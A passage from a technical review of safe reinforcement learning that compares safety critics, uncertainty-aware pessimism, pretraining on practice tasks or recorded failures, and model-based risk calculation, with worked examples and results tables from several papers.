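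The sampling term also looks too optimistic. It shrinks like $1/N$ in the theorem but like $1/\sqrt N$ in the paper's later proof about total failures. The second is the usual rate for a frequency estimated from independent trials, and under it a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 10 rather than 100. Under either rate, the error is largest at the start. If the true failure rate is 10%, a batch of twenty episodes has a 12% chance of containing no failures. The algorithm then sets the threshold to its most permissive value, although the policy fails at more than three times the allowed rate of $\chi = 0.03$.

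Under a further theorem, the total number of failures over $T$ steps grows at most like $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem requires $\chi$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, so the agent may fail more often at first than later. For a floor of 400 tiles with four moves, ignoring constants, the bound falls below an average of one failure per step only after 1,600 steps. The experiments use continuous states, so $|S|$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

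### Failures during training

The method nevertheless reduced failures in simulation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five tasks:

- a point-like agent crossing a maze with traps, which fails after 25 steps spent inside them;
- a simulated car in a similar maze;
- a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it;
- the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area;
- a four-legged robot walking without falling.

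The conservative critic was compared with CPO, an algorithm with no safety mechanism, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a method that used twenty critics to measure epistemic uncertainty. It cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the twenty-critic method also reached almost zero failures eventually, but later, so the benefit was largest early in training.

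Early training was still far from safe. With various thresholds, the failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the permitted level. Even an average failure rate of 10% over those episodes would mean 50 failures. Failures occurred even with $\chi = 0$, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to early errors in the critic's neural network, which their theory doesn't account for. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures but slower learning.

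It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the overestimate. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$ gave nearly the same performance, although the formula above suggests the push should differ by a factor of 100. The filter, the Lagrange multiplier and the limit on policy changes may account for part of the benefit.

### Caution where critics disagree

A conservative critic treats an action as risky when the current policy chooses it more often than it appears in the recorded data. Alternatively, the agent can measure epistemic uncertainty directly and be cautious where it is high. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied this second approach to a small off-road car learning to drive as fast as possible without crashing or rolling over.

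One approach gives the agent several critics, each of which predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. The agent combines these distributions with equal weight and judges each action by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. Suppose four critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, while the fifth gives equal chances to 10 and to 0, which represents a crash. The combined distribution has a 10% chance of a crash, so its mean is 9, but the average of its worst 10% is 0. If the agent instead calculated the average of the worst 10% for each critic separately and then averaged the results, it would get 8. Combining the distributions first therefore makes the agent more cautious when the critics disagree.

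Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover that fits this pattern. Just before the rollover, only one critic predicted a low value, so the mean prediction stayed fairly high but the CVaR fell sharply. If all the critics had wrongly predicted high values, the CVaR would have stayed high too.

Two further mechanisms deal with actions the car hasn't tried. The first trains the critics to make more uncertain, spread-out predictions for actions outside the current speed limit. The second starts with a low speed limit and adjusts it to increase the CVaR. The limit rises only while the critics' predictions for speeds near it have low uncertainty, so the car learns at low speed first and extends what it has learned to slightly higher speeds.

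In simulation, the researchers counted rollovers, or falls for a two-legged running robot, over 250,000 training steps. They compared the full method with SAC (a standard algorithm without a safety mechanism), an ordinary safety critic, and versions of their method with parts removed. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Failures, flat ground | Failures, bumpy ground | Failures, running robot | Final speed on flat ground |
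|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 | 5.87 m/s |
| Ordinary safety critic | 245 | 265 | 63 | 5.91 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 | 6.81 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 | 6.10 m/s |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 | 6.92 m/s |

Both parts reduced failures substantially, but the evidence that they prevent early failures is stronger for the adaptive limits. Stachowicz and Levine report that the car without these limits quickly learned to drive fast and had many more failures early in training. For the version without epistemic uncertainty, they report only the total number of failures, which doesn't show when the extra ones happened. The clearest evidence about early training therefore concerns a rule that the designers supplied, that slow driving is fairly safe. Stachowicz and Levine also note that the comparison with the ordinary safety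 critic is somewhat unfair, because Srinivasan and colleagues designed that method for an agent that first practises unsafe actions elsewhere.

On the real car, RACER failed twice, compared with four times for SAC. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 m/s, while all of RACER's were at lower speeds. RACER also reached a higher top speed, 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. The failure counts are small enough to differ by chance, but early failures at low speed are less likely to damage the car, even if their number doesn't fall. Moderate caution also made the simulated car faster in the end. Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes or less sharply reduced performance.

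*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses similar pessimism for a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic has five networks that each estimate the chance that the robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps, and the agent averages roughly the two lowest estimates. For estimates of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.70 and 0.40, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the pessimistic average is 0.55.

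The separate store of failures also makes the robot more cautious, because 80% of each training batch comes from it, which raises the predicted risk. But the store is empty until the robot first falls, and until then all five networks learn to predict safety.

The filter changes each action just enough to meet a safety condition, but it allows some violation of the condition when the networks disagree. Its correction is proportional to

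$$\frac{1}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of predicted safety with respect to the action, $\sigma$ is the networks' standard deviation and $\lambda$ is a penalty, set to 1,000. Greater uncertainty makes the correction smaller, which is the opposite of caution. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the effect is negligible if $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is 1, but it nearly halves the correction if $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is 0.0001. The filter is therefore most likely to loosen where the critic is uncertain and its predictions barely depend on the action. This could easily describe a network early in training.

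The main experiments test how well the trained robot copes with pushes, noise and rough ground, not how often it fell while learning. On flat ground with pushes, the more cautious critic missed 8% of unsafe cases, against 17% for an earlier fall predictor called SafeFall, but it raised false alarms in 7% of safe cases, against 2%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of about 62% for both predictors, so the exact figures may be wrong. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while looking 50 steps ahead made the filter intervene too often.

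### The cost of caution

Early penalties can make an agent too cautious even if it wasn't designed to be. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* attributes the lasting effect of these penalties partly to primacy bias, the tendency of an agent's earliest experiences to shape what it learns later.

The paper demonstrates this on a small grid representing an island, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. Each episode uses one of four maps at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. A standard agent learned low reward estimates for every state, even those away from the water. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three tiles near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water, explored more widely and learned the best route. Because the agents estimated reward rather than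 failure probability, the experiment shows excessive pessimism in value estimates, not in a safety critic. A real agent also wouldn't know the distance to the water at the start.

The paper's method replaces this distance with a learned one. A network predicts the probability of each possible number of steps until the next unsafe state. The agent receives this prediction as part of its input, and no filter acts on it. The network learns from the agent's experience under many earlier policies, so it depends less on the current policy's behavior. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, adding the prediction to CPO reduced the average number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the final reward from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, it raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced total cost from 2,715 to 1,997.

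So a better description of danger can reduce both failures and excessive caution. The agent still needs failures, since the network labels every state in a failure-free episode as safe. The paper also describes a case like the corridor to the pit. A state at the start of a long one-way track towards danger gets a low risk because the danger is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer avoid it.

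In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that the conservative critic raises estimated cost over large areas, which makes merely unfamiliar actions hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. This also interferes with policy training, which uses the slope of the estimated cost to find safer actions, because the slope almost disappears when every action looks about equally dangerous.

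Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates pessimism where the critic is uncertain or expects high cost. It measures uncertainty as

$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \kappa I\Big)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ shows how the critic's output for this example responds to each of its weights, the $g_i$ show the same for the examples in the training batch, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. If a hundred examples in the batch affect the weights in the same way, each has an uncertainty of about 0.01. An example unlike any other has an uncertainty of about 1. The pessimistic part of the loss then has the weight

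$$\tilde u = \log(1+u)\times\begin{cases}2 & \text{if predicted cost is above the batch average,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At equal predicted cost, the unusual example gets about 70 times the weight of the common one. The penalty needs checking before anyone implements it. According to the text, it makes the critic overestimate the cost of untried alternatives, but minimising the formula as printed would lower that estimate.

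A second step is then meant to reduce the uncertainty by moving the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards an average of the costs recorded nearby, with closer records counting more. A limit on each change keeps the critic stable. This works if cost varies smoothly. But if the robot has visited a tile beside the pit only once, and all the nearest records are harmless, the step lowers the estimate for that tile without any new evidence, so it can remove justified caution as well as excess caution.

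Bethell and colleagues report that the error in the new critic's slopes was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The effect on safety is less clear. They cite a reduction in cost of almost 40% in a task where a car must press the right button and avoid hazards, but this is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism, whose cost averaged 9.50 per episode during training. The new critic reduced the average to 6.02 and the conservative critic to 5.57, though the new critic earned more reward. In another driving task, the new critic did better than the conservative one on both cost and reward, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

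Tests of the trained agents show the trade-off most clearly. The table gives the average cost per episode and the success rate over ten runs of two button tasks, the second with more hazards. The cost limit was 5 in both tasks.

| Agent | Cost, first task | Success, first task | Cost, second task | Success, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
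| Conservative safety critic | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

In the second task, the agent with the ordinary critic was completely safe but never finished the task. The Uncertain Safety Critic's selective pessimism let its agent finish every time, but that agent incurred about three times the cost its designers permitted. Costs also varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the last two agents is uncertain.

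The method also has an easier learning problem than the one described earlier, because it receives a graded cost at every step, such as the severity of a collision, instead of a single flag for catastrophic failure. A robot can learn this way from many small collisions, but not from falling into a pit it can't leave.

### When every action is unknown

With no earlier data, none of these methods can distinguish safe unknown actions from dangerous ones. At the two doors described earlier, a fully pessimistic critic assigns both a risk of 1. A filter that refuses both keeps the agent out of the trap only if the agent can stay where it is. If it has to choose a door, picking the one with the lower estimate is no better than choosing at random.

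Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the two doors are equally unfamiliar. It helps once the agent has some familiar actions to fall back on. In the experiments, designers often supplied these. RACER's car started at low speed, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues started their four-legged robot with a controller that could already stand. In the car maze, they also tried giving the agent, before training, 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe, which significantly lowered its failure rate.

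RACER's gradual approach also works better when there are warning signs before a failure. If a car nearly rolls over at one speed, that is some evidence that slightly higher speeds are dangerous. But a robot crossing a dry floor can reach the edge of a pit without any sign that the next step is different.

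## Can risk be learned before the real task begins?

A safety critic usually has to be trained on failures before it can predict them, but those failures don't have to happen on the real task. A robot can fall into a simulated pit a thousand times without being damaged. It can also practise on an easier version of the task, or learn from records of earlier accidents. Srinivasan and colleagues list several such sources: simulation, a robot that moves slowly, practice with a person present, and data on past incidents such as car crashes. There may be just as many early errors, but they happen where people can tolerate them. How well the critic protects the agent on the real task depends on how closely the practice resembled it.

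### Practising with failures allowed

Safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), introduced by Srinivasan and colleagues in 2020, was an early neural version of this idea. It uses a practice task and a target task that have the same states, actions and definition of failure, but can differ in their rewards and in how the environment responds to actions.

During practice, the agent alternates between exploring without a filter and acting with one. While it explores, the standard algorithm SAC improves its policy. SAC rewards variety in the agent's actions, so the agent sees many dangerous situations. The agent then switches the filter on and runs a few complete episodes, which it stores separately to train the critic.

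The separate store exists because the critic should estimate the risk of the filtered policy, which will act on the target task. Suppose the full records show the robot stepping back from the edge of the pit 100 times. An early random policy was in control after 40 of those steps, and the robot fell in half of those cases. The filtered policy was in control after the other 60, and the robot never fell. A critic that averages over all 100 would estimate the risk of stepping back as 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter would then reject the safest move available because of what a discarded policy did afterwards.

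In theory, the critic's training target should use the next action that the filtered policy would choose. In their code, Srinivasan and colleagues use the unfiltered policy's action instead because, they explain, the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training and falsely rejects most of the safe actions that would lead to more reward. A likely cause is that a network with outputs between 0 and 1 often starts near 0.5, well above their usual threshold of 0.1. Using the unfiltered policy gets training started, but it makes the critic overestimate the filtered policy's risk if the unfiltered policy is riskier.

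Practice also has to cover the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, so the agent looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. Exploring this way on a real machine would be reckless. The designers also choose the threshold and the discount during practice, because trying different values on the target task would be unsafe.

On the target task, the filter checks several actions sampled from the policy. If the estimated risk of every action is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. As in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, a Lagrange multiplier also penalises estimated risk during policy training. The published algorithm for this phase updates the policy but not the critic, so any error the critic has after practice remains.

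The default discount of 0.7 also gives little weight to distant failures. A failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of only 0.08, so the filter would let through an action that leads to it even if the critic were perfectly trained.

### Three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. In the second, a four-legged robot practises walking at 0.3 m/s and then must learn to run at 0.4 m/s without falling. In the third, a robot hand practises rotating a cube by 90 degrees and then must rotate it further without dropping it.

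During learning on the bridge task, the agent fell only 1% of the time, and no other method was safe. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an agent trained by SAC alone. Both agents had practised on the same easier task, so the difference comes from the critic and its filter. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but SAC eventually turned the cube better. Srinivasan and colleagues think the filter was sometimes too cautious on this task.

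The threshold also worked as intended. On the bridge task, the agent went around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and over the bridge at 0.2.

These failure rates leave out any failures during practice. Practice lasted 500,000 steps by default, as long as the target task, and the hand practised for a million steps. An episode of the walking task lasts at most 500 steps, so 500,000 steps contain at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot still fell at least about 50 times. That's a large improvement for a simulated robot, but it wouldn't be enough where a single fall is unacceptable.

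### Recorded failures and learned skills

In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns which regions are dangerous from recorded constraint violations, rather than from a practice task, before it starts learning the real task. The task policy is then trained only to maximize reward, and a separate recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely.

SQRL has no separate recovery policy, so it can only choose among actions sampled from the task policy. If the task policy has learned to run straight ahead, all of those actions may be unsafe. A recovery policy can produce a different action, though it also has to be trained on relevant data.

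*Recovery RL* compared the method with five earlier ones in six simulated settings and on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. The paper reports that the method had a higher ratio of successes to violations than the next best method in every setting, by a factor of 2 to 20 in simulation and 3 on the physical robot. This ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations has the same ratio as one with 10 successes and 1 violation.

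Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, used records to learn safe skills instead of a separate risk estimate. A generative model learns to turn an abstract command into a concrete movement, and the agent later learns which commands to give. The model's training raises the probability of recorded safe actions and lowers that of recorded unsafe ones:

$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c).$$

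Here $c$ summarizes the last few camera images and can include the position of objects that are no longer visible. Commands near the centre of the permitted range produce the most probable movements, so the designers can make the agent safer by narrowing the range. In the main experiment, they chose a range in which at most 15% of the recorded actions were unsafe.

In each task, a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides, as in the children's game Operation. Slack and colleagues recorded a scripted controller with random noise added to its movements, and labelled each step as safe or unsafe. They then trained several agents on six of the harder tasks for 50,000 steps each. The table compares SAFER with PARROT, an earlier method that learns skills only from good examples, and with SAC, which learns from scratch.

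| Task | Violations, SAC | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success rate, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 83% |

SAFER had the fewest violations on every task, but the benefit varied a lot. It nearly eliminated violations on the sixth task but still touched the container 1,707 times on the fifth. On tasks 3 and 4, its difference from PARROT is small compared with the variation between runs. Slack and colleagues counted violations from the first step of the new task, so the table shows what the agent gained from earlier data.

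### A cautious policy as a starting point

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a target that doesn't change with the learning policy. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the policy prior, learned from a simulator or old records. The prior stays fixed, and the critic estimates the cost of handing control to it.

The agent has a budget $d$ for the expected cost of an episode. Before each step, it checks whether it could still hand over without exceeding this budget. It follows its own policy $\pi_n$ in episode $n$ only if

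$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q^{\hat\pi}_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q^{\hat\pi}_{c,n}$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost if it takes action $a_t$ and the prior policy $\hat\pi$ then takes over. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. Ignoring discounting, it may try an action if the estimated cost from there is 5, but not if it is 7.

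The estimate is high because it adds a penalty for uncertainty. The agent trains several neural networks to predict what happens next, and their disagreement $\sigma_n$ measures how little it knows about an action:

$$Q^{\hat\pi}_{c,n}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

At first, the networks' predictions differ for unfamiliar actions, so the estimated risk is high and the agent often hands over control. As the agent gathers data, the predictions become more similar and it can act on its own more often.

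The agent improves its own policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the real agent would have to hand over to the prior policy, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertain actions encourages it to gather useful data. In an experiment without these early endings, costs stayed high on two tasks because the agent had no signal that it was triggering the prior policy.

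### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. This is the kind of early protection García and Fernández asked for, but the proof assumes a lot of prior knowledge.

| Assumption | What it would mean for the robot beside the pit |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution | The floor doesn't have rare, unusually slippery days |
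| Movement, reward and cost change smoothly, at known maximum rates | A slightly different step has a slightly different result |
| The complexity of the environment's behaviour has a known limit | A limited amount of data reveals how the floor behaves elsewhere |
| The model's stated uncertainty covers the truth | If all the networks agree, they are approximately right |
| The prior policy is safe in every environment that initial knowledge allows | The cautious policy works on the real floor, however slippery it turns out to be |

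The second assumption does not suit a sharp edge well, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether the robot falls. The last assumption requires that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. This is stricter than it first appears, because it includes states the prior policy would never visit by itself but where the learning agent may hand over control.

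The guarantee also concerns average cost, not individual accidents. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that costs 10 counts as only about 0.5 if it happens at step 300. If the only cost is a flag for falling into the pit, the cost so far is always 0 until the agent falls in, and the rule becomes an ordinary filter on the prior policy's risk. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to limit the probability of entering particular states and how to learn from a single run without resets.

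A second theorem guarantees sublinear total regret if the environment isn't too complex. The bound grows like $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn. If $\Gamma$ grows as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound is linear.

### From simulators to a real car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the prior policy had trained with. They compared it with three other methods that started from the same prior policy. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. It also performed at least as well as every other method that respected the limit. The experiments measured undiscounted cost, so late accidents counted as much as early ones, unlike in the theorem.

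The next experiment used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward while keeping its average cost within the limit. It did equally well on safety when the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving.

The car experiment is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but the car could have hit a tyre and still kept its average cost within the limit. The cost of a collision depended on the car's speed, so the agent could learn from light contact.

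Another experiment shows how much the prior policy contributes to learning. The agent had to reach a target half as wide as the one the prior policy had trained on. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when they could hand control to the prior policy when in danger. An agent that started from the prior policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup stayed safe, but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

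### The cost of starting without estimates

None of these experiments compares a pretrained critic with the same critic trained from the first step of the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on two simulated city maps. The agent must drive to a goal without hitting pedestrians, who stand on the shortest route during school hours. The larger map also has a military zone that is always forbidden.

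The agent doesn't choose each small movement. It chooses an option, a longer behaviour such as "drive up to the next intersection". The critic estimates the probability that the whole option will be safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T_o$ is the number of steps the option takes. Hand-written rules and sensors for the four neighbouring cells supply the probability for each step. If an option takes ten steps and each is 99% safe, the option is about 90% safe.

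The options, like SOOPER's prior policy, don't change during training, so the critic has a fixed target and can learn from data collected by any policy that chooses between them. In SQRL, by contrast, old data could make the critic too pessimistic.

The agent multiplies its preference for each option by the option's estimated safety, rather than applying a threshold, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If its preferences for two options are equal and their safety estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. An untrained critic gives no protection under this method. If it gives every option the same estimate, such as 0.5, the rescaling cancels the estimate out and the agent behaves as if it had no critic.

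Ascari and colleagues ran each method ten times for 500,000 steps. On the large map, the agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. The agent that trained its critic while learning the task had 87% fewer violations than an agent with no safety mechanism and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. These two were the only other agents that reliably solved the task. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous movement with probability 0.3 regardless of the action it chose, so it couldn't always stop or turn in time. The table shows the reductions on that map.

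| Compared with, on the smaller map | Critic pretrained | Critic trained during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | 99% fewer violations | 80% fewer |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Filter that looks one step ahead | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The gap between the two critics is larger than it looks in percentages. In the runs Ascari and colleagues used to tune the Lagrangian agent, the settings they chose averaged 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the smaller one. If the final runs were similar, the agent without a pretrained critic had about 130 violations on the large map and 15 on the smaller one, while the agent with one had about 1 on the smaller map. These figures are rough because the tuning used only three runs per setting. They still indicate roughly how many violations can occur when an agent starts without risk estimates, even if its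 method learns quickly and reduces violations by 80% or more.

The comparison tests pretraining under ideal conditions. The critic practised on the same map, with correct rules and error-free sensors, so the transfer could not introduce errors. The totals also leave out violations during pretraining. If the critic needed as many violations to learn in pretraining as it would have needed during the task, pretraining would still have the advantage of moving them before the task, but it would not reduce the total.

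### When the environment behaves differently

Outside such experiments, practice and reality nearly always differ. Suppose the robot practises on a dry floor, where each move along the edge of the pit has a 2% chance of a fall. For the route across tiles A and B, a perfectly trained critic learns a risk of 0.04 at A. On the real floor, each move has a 10% chance of a fall, so the risk at A is 0.19. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 should block the move from A, but it allows the move because the critic's estimate is still 0.04. More practice on the dry floor wouldn't help, because the critic has already learned the risk there correctly.

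If the practice floor is more slippery than the real one, the critic overestimates the risk. This error is safer than an underestimate but, like other overestimates, it may persist. If each move on the practice floor has a 20% chance of a fall, the critic learns a risk of 0.20 at B, and the filter then blocks a move whose real risk is only 0.10.

SQRL's guarantee doesn't cover either case. The proof assumes that the critic gives the correct failure probability, but defines that probability using the practice environment's dynamics. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. A move with a 5% chance of ending in the pit violates this assumption if the threshold is 10%.

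SQRL tolerated some change in experiments. It still worked when Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under the four-legged robot's feet by 25% after practice. It also performed well when they varied the friction and the robot's weight at random. But extra grip is probably a milder test than reduced grip, at least for a robot that might slip.

Wendl and colleagues prepare for such differences by training the prior policy in many versions of the simulator. For one task, they varied the length of a pole and the strength of the motor. They also added a cost wherever the versions gave different predictions of what would happen next. The simulated race-car task changed more than a setting, because the practice version left out how tyres interact with the ground and the later version included it. SOOPER also stayed within its limits when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25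 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the prior policy had trained without noise.

All this depends on the prior policy being cautious enough for the real environment, as Wendl and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could test the policy on the real machine, but by the rule of three, it would take about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a 1% risk of failure per trial with 95% confidence.

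### When practice leaves out a danger

A critic can also be wrong about situations that practice didn't include. SQRL's proof assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later, which is difficult to achieve when the target task differs from practice. A robot that practised at 0.3 m/s is unlikely to have visited the states it will pass through at 0.4 m/s, where it needs the critic most. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the handling of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

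What the agent observes affects how widely it can apply what it has learned. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a danger classifier on a 10-by-10 grid with one moving obstacle. The agent practised for 4,000 episodes, choosing 60% of its actions at random. The classifier learned to recognise states that had been followed by a collision within two steps. The researchers then used it on new 15-by-15 grids. When it detected danger, a hand-written policy moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or kept it still.

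The classifier could work on a larger grid because it received the distance to the obstacle and the directions of the agent and the obstacle, not their positions on the map. It reached an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.83, a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. This F1 score corresponds to about two errors for every five dangerous states the classifier correctly identified. If half of the errors were missed dangers, it missed about one dangerous state in six.

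The classifier's inputs may explain some of its errors. An obstacle two tiles above the agent and moving down is approaching, while one two tiles below and moving down is leaving. The classifier can't distinguish them because both have the same distance and direction of movement. It also learned about only one kind of danger, so its training wouldn't have taught it to recognise a pit in a new grid.

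SOOPER's penalty for disagreement among its networks is meant to address this problem by treating unfamiliar actions as risky instead of safe. But like an ensemble of critics, the networks may all make the same mistake, for example by predicting that the flat floor continues past the edge of the pit.

### When the records contain no failures

Many useful records come from skilled people or well-tested controllers, which rarely fail. A safety critic can't learn much from these records because, like an agent's experience before its first fall, they contain few or no failures.

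An agent that learns to copy the actions in such records can still act unsafely, even though all of those actions were safe. Generative models often assign a high probability to inputs unlike their training data, and Slack and colleagues found that PARROT, which learned only from good examples, rated many unsafe actions as likely. On three of the six grasping tasks, it touched the container more often than SAC, which had no earlier data. SAC almost never lifted the object, so it may have reached into the container less often. Still, the comparison shows that learning from safe examples doesn't always make an agent safer than starting without earlier data.

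SAFER avoids this problem by including failures in its training data, and Slack and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work where no failures have been recorded and none can be simulated. Their data contained unsafe steps partly because they deliberately added noise to the controller. Adding noise is easy when a failure means touching the side of a box. With a helicopter, it would have to be done in a simulator, and the differences between the simulator and reality would matter again.

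Wendl and colleagues' second experiment with the race car suggests another option. The ten minutes of recorded driving came from a policy that was already cautious, so they probably contained few collisions. The researchers trained the new prior policy with an extra cost wherever their model was uncertain, rather than taking the absence of collisions as a sign of safety. This favored a policy that stayed close to the recorded situations, and the car could extend its range later, on the real track.

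## Can risk be computed from a model or a prior?

An agent can calculate failure probabilities before its first step, without any record of failures, if it has a model of its environment that specifies which states are unsafe and how likely each action is to lead to each state. Designers rarely know all of this, so methods differ in what designers supply and what the agent has to learn.

### Calculating risk without a fall

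Suppose there are only three states: the robot is in the middle of the floor, at the edge of the pit or in the pit. In the middle, it can wait, which is always safe, or approach the edge, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. At the edge, it has two actions:

- retreat, which takes it to the middle with probability 0.8, leaves it at the edge with probability 0.1 and drops it into the pit with probability 0.1;
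- walk on, which leaves it at the edge with probability 0.7 and drops it into the pit with probability 0.3.

The robot can calculate the risk of falling within $n$ steps from the risk of falling within $n-1$ steps, a technique called dynamic programming:

$$\rho^{n}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{n-1}(s'), \qquad \rho^{n}(s) = \min_a \rho^{n}(s,a).$$

The pit always has a risk of 1, and the other two states start at 0. For example, the risk of retreating is 0.1 over one step and 0.11 over two steps ($0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1$).

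| Steps considered | Approach the edge | Retreat | Walk on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.111 | 0.377 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.378 |

As with bootstrapping, the warning travels back one state at a time, but each step back costs a little arithmetic instead of a fall.

The minimum in the formula assumes that the robot takes the safest action at every later step, so the risk of 0.1 for approaching the edge applies to a robot that approaches once, retreats and then waits. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 would allow each approach, and a robot that approached the edge 20 times would have an 88% chance of falling.

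The result is also accurate only if the transition probabilities are. If the floor is wetter than the designers thought, so that a retreat ends in the pit with probability 0.2 and reaches the middle with probability 0.7, the true risk of approaching the edge is 0.2. The robot still calculates 0.1, however many steps it considers.

### Beliefs about transition probabilities

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can keep a belief about them and update it after each move. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) represents this belief by a Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. The distribution has one number $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$, and the expected probability of reaching $j$ is $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these numbers. Whenever the agent takes the action in that state,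 it adds 1 to the number for the next state it reached. The starting numbers are the prior, and they work like moves the agent made before training.

Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can see which states within a certain number of steps are unsafe, as a robot with sensors might, so it doesn't have to fall into the pit to find it. The agent then computes a mean risk $\bar\rho$ by applying the calculation above to its expected probabilities, looking no further ahead than it can see.

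Two actions can have the same mean risk although the agent knows one of them much better, so it also estimates the variance of the risk:

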